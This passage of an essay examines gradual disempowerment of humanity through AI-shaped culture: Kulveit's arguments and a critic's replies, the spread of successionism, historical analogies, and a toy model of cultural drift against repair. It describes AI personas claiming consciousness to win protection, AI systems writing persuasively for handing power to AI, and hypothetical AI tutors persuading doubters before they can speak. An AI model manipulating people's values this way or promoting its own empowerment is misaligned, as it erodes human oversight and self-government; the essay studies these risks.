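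The critic argues that people who stay rich will probably keep their influence over culture too. AI systems may produce nearly everything, but they will have to produce what people pay for. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who choose more wisely and flourish. The critic expects people to have some control even over culture that passes only between AI systems, since people would rather deal with systems whose habits do them good. The critic does not present this argument as conclusive.

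Kulveit replied that economists usually treat consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. If votes and purchases express tastes that people learnt from AI, elections and markets will faithfully reflect those tastes. He also claimed that people with almost no economic power already influence the very rich. His example was anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he believes affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times wealthier than the people who run them.

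The critic answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture and would therefore control them, unlike the strangers behind those accounts. An owner can change what a system promotes, but may have learnt their own tastes from that system. If only a few people own the systems, everyone else may lose influence over culture to them, which would concentrate power among humans rather than disempower humanity as a whole.

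The argument from status has a similar weakness, because people also learn from their culture whom to admire. If spending all day with an AI companion became a mark of refinement, people might copy those who did it. Poverty and illness are hard to make attractive, but loneliness or a loss of curiosity might be easier to mistake for a good life.

Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations cannot protect culture reliably, because people use them only when they recognise a harm. He proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, whose decisions would bind regulators. The assemblies would set rules for whole classes of AI product before release. Each would work in 18-month cycles, far slower than AI develops, so he would also require companies to seek permission before launching any new kind of cultural product. The assemblies' members would come from the culture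 they were supposed to protect, so the plan depends on starting before that culture has changed much.

### Coming to favour replacement

A culture might distract people from their loss of influence, or even lead them to welcome it. Critch feared a small minority who would knowingly let machines replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit explains how this attitude might spread.

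He starts from tensions that people want to escape. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, yet want to see themselves as good. Other people grieve at the thought that machines will make their talents unnecessary, or have learnt from centuries of progress to expect good things from technology. An idea that relieves such discomfort has an advantage over competing ideas, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

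Ideas that could weaken people's hold on culture already exist. Some people despise humanity for its cruelty. Others extend the moral argument against racism to a supposed prejudice against digital minds, or, like the roboticist Hans Moravec, think of AI systems as humanity's "mind children". AI personas can spread these ideas too. Where nobody moderates them, the personas that claim to be conscious and win people's protection tend to multiply. Developers work against this tendency because they want assistants that seem harmless and content.

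One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that this method could discredit almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI catastrophe partly because it makes them feel they have secret knowledge. Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, for example in helping people predict things or cooperate. He argued that successionism has no such direct use and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he describes, so he thinks its spread needs a different explanation. He granted that belief in AI catastrophe is also a strange and interesting case. His account is plausible, but he offers no data on how common successionism is or why individual people adopt it.

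If most voters came to favour giving AI systems property, offices and votes, they could do so legally. People would then have lost culture first, and the economy and the state soon afterwards. The critic imagines a version of this in which people don't object when AI systems waste resources on worthless projects, and say that it isn't for them to judge. But the critic doubts that it would go so far, for two reasons. People who expect long and comfortable lives should be more afraid of dying. Radical cultural change has also often come as an older generation died off, which would happen much more slowly if people lived far longer.

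Some people would not regard the outcome as a loss. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants could join the society that replaced theirs, as voters, workers and parents. It is much less clear what place humans' descendants would have in a society of machines.

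### Peoples, reformers and kings

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, but they do not discuss the conquest that put those cultures in that position. Indigenous peoples lost land, self-government and many lives as well as cultural influence. Governments then suppressed what remained of Indigenous cultures. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving, from 1885 to 1951, and boarding schools in Canada and the United States punished children for speaking their own languages.

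The Cherokee changed their culture a great deal while they still governed themselves. In the 1820s they adopted a writing system invented by Sequoyah, who was himself Cherokee. They also wrote a constitution and started a newspaper. They chose these changes and kept control over their culture. In 1838 American soldiers drove most of them from their land, and thousands died. The comparison with Indigenous cultures therefore shows how badly a culture can fare when its people lose everything else, but it is poor evidence that people can lose culture alone.

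Japan after 1868 is a better test of what happens when a people keeps its state. The new Meiji government feared Western domination and wanted to make Japan strong enough to resist it. Within a decade it had introduced compulsory schooling, replaced the calendar and forbidden most samurai to wear swords in public. Western powers limited Japan's sovereignty by keeping their own courts there for their citizens until 1899, but the Japanese government chose what to import and could reverse its choices. In 1890 an imperial statement on education stressed loyalty and respect for parents, partly in reaction to Western influence, and in 1897 a law funded and protected old temples and shrines.

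Meiji Japan shows that a culture can change very quickly without its people losing their state. The government also reversed part of a change it had encouraged. But only about 1 per cent of the population could vote in the first national election, in 1890, so for most Japanese the new culture came from above. And the people who passed it on were human and had to live with the results.

Europe's kings may be the closest example of people who lost control of culture while they still had money and law. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that kings and nobles gave up some power because the writing of brilliant commoners such as Voltaire persuaded them that they should. In this comparison, AI systems would be the commoners, producing the best writing and arguing that people should transfer power to AI.

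The same participant argued that the French court put up with Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty, whereas people might need only 1 per cent of the AI systems that produce culture to make pro-human work that is as engaging as anything from the other 99 per cent. If audiences preferred the pro-human work, it would win. This is a strong reply unless people's tastes have already shifted away from such work.

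The same discussion also shows that persuasion wasn't the main reason for the kings' decline. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and James II was deposed. If the comparison holds, people who lost the argument over culture might not keep the economy and the state for long, but the timing would probably depend on force.

### Drift against repair

A small model with invented numbers can show when culture would collapse by itself. Let $c$ be human influence over culture, from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the economic and political power people still have, also from 0 to 1. Each year, influence changes at the rate

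$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -dc + kpc(1-c).$$

Drift removes a fraction $d$ of the remaining influence, and $k$ measures how well people repair the damage. Repair depends on $p$ because it takes money and law, and on $c$ because people need to remember what they have lost, care about it and know how to teach it. The factor $1-c$ slows repair as less damage remains.

If $kp$ is greater than $d$, influence settles at

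$$c^* = 1 - \frac{d}{kp}.$$

Otherwise it falls towards zero. With $d = 0.1$ and $k = 0.3$, people who keep all their power ($p = 1$) keep about 0.67 of their influence over culture. If $p$ drops to 0.25, their influence falls to zero, even though drift is no faster. Economic and political losses could spread to culture in this way.

Culture can also collapse while people keep all their power. If power ($p$) stays at 1 but drift ($d$) rises to 0.35, even the best possible repair can't keep up. Influence drops from 0.67 to 0.10 in about 15 years and keeps falling towards zero.

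This collapse happens only if drift is fast and repair depends on culture. If repair needed only money and law, its term would be $kp(1-c)$, and the same rapid drift would leave influence at about 0.46. Real cases suggest that repair needs surviving culture as well as money and law. Hawaiians began to rebuild their language in the 1980s, after most families had stopped raising children in it. They had legal support, but they also needed elderly speakers to teach the children. Archives can replace some living teachers if people want to use them, as when Jewish revivalists made Hebrew an everyday language again after many centuries in which people had used it mostly for prayer and scholarship.

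In the model, influence can recover from any level above zero, as long as people keep $p$ at 1 and are willing to slow the drift. For example, if drift has reduced $c$ to 0.10 and people then use their power to bring $d$ back down to 0.1, influence recovers to 0.5 in about 14 years.

They may not be willing, however, if their votes and purchases follow the culture. Let $q$ be the share of their power that does. People can then bring to bear on repair only

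$$p = 1 - q + qc.$$

When $c$ is high, people use nearly all their power to protect human influence. When $c$ is low, they use the share $q$ for whatever they have learned to value from the new culture. In the table, drift stays at the ordinary rate, with $d = 0.1$ and $k = 0.3$.

| Share of power that follows culture ($q$) | Where influence settles if it starts high | Level it must exceed to recover |
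|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | it never recovers |

With $q$ at 0.7, a temporary burst of rapid drift can do permanent damage. If it pushes influence below 0.10, influence keeps falling even after drift returns to its ordinary rate. People still have their money and their elections, which they could use to restore their culture, but too few of them want to.

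No one knows how large $q$ is, and it needn't be the same for everyone. Old people, religious minorities and foreign countries may keep values that the dominant culture has lost, and they could begin the repair. The model also leaves out competition between companies and countries, which might stop people from slowing the drift even if they wanted to.

### Getting what a culture taught people to want

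*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes between human values losing influence, power becoming concentrated in a few hands, and everybody losing power at once. In a hypothetical country in 2060, four fifths of voters choose to spend most public money on computers that compose music for other computers. They learnt to admire such music from the AI tutors that brought them up. Officials count the votes honestly and carry out the decision. Human values may have lost influence in this country even though no citizen has lost the vote.

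Everyone gets their wishes from their culture, so that alone can't show that something is wrong with the voters' wishes. Philosophers have looked for a narrower fault in what they call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately trying to be content with what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to expect little and report that they are satisfied, so their satisfaction is a bad measure of how they are treated.

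Successionism could be an adaptive preference of this sort. If machines would do better at everything a person could contribute, that person may decide that human contributions never mattered much. The idea fits the voters of 2060 less well, because they could listen to as much human music as they liked, but their tutors had taught them to prefer something else.

Some influences damage people's ability to want things for themselves. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz discusses the men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration because of their beliefs. They did what they said they wanted, and seemed to harm themselves by doing it. Metz argues that cults can undermine or destroy a person's sense of self and competence as an agent. A society could suffer something similar, but showing that it had would take far more evidence than a strange taste in music, since people with a strong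 sense of self can also hold values that their grandparents would have hated.

People keep their influence over culture if their reactions can still change what it teaches. If a neighbour who hated the music could persuade the voters, and the tutors would then teach something different, people would still be steering their culture, however odd it had become. They would lose that influence if the tutors noticed and persuaded every doubter before the doubter could speak to anyone else. The government would still obey the vote, but voters would only express what the tutors had taught them.
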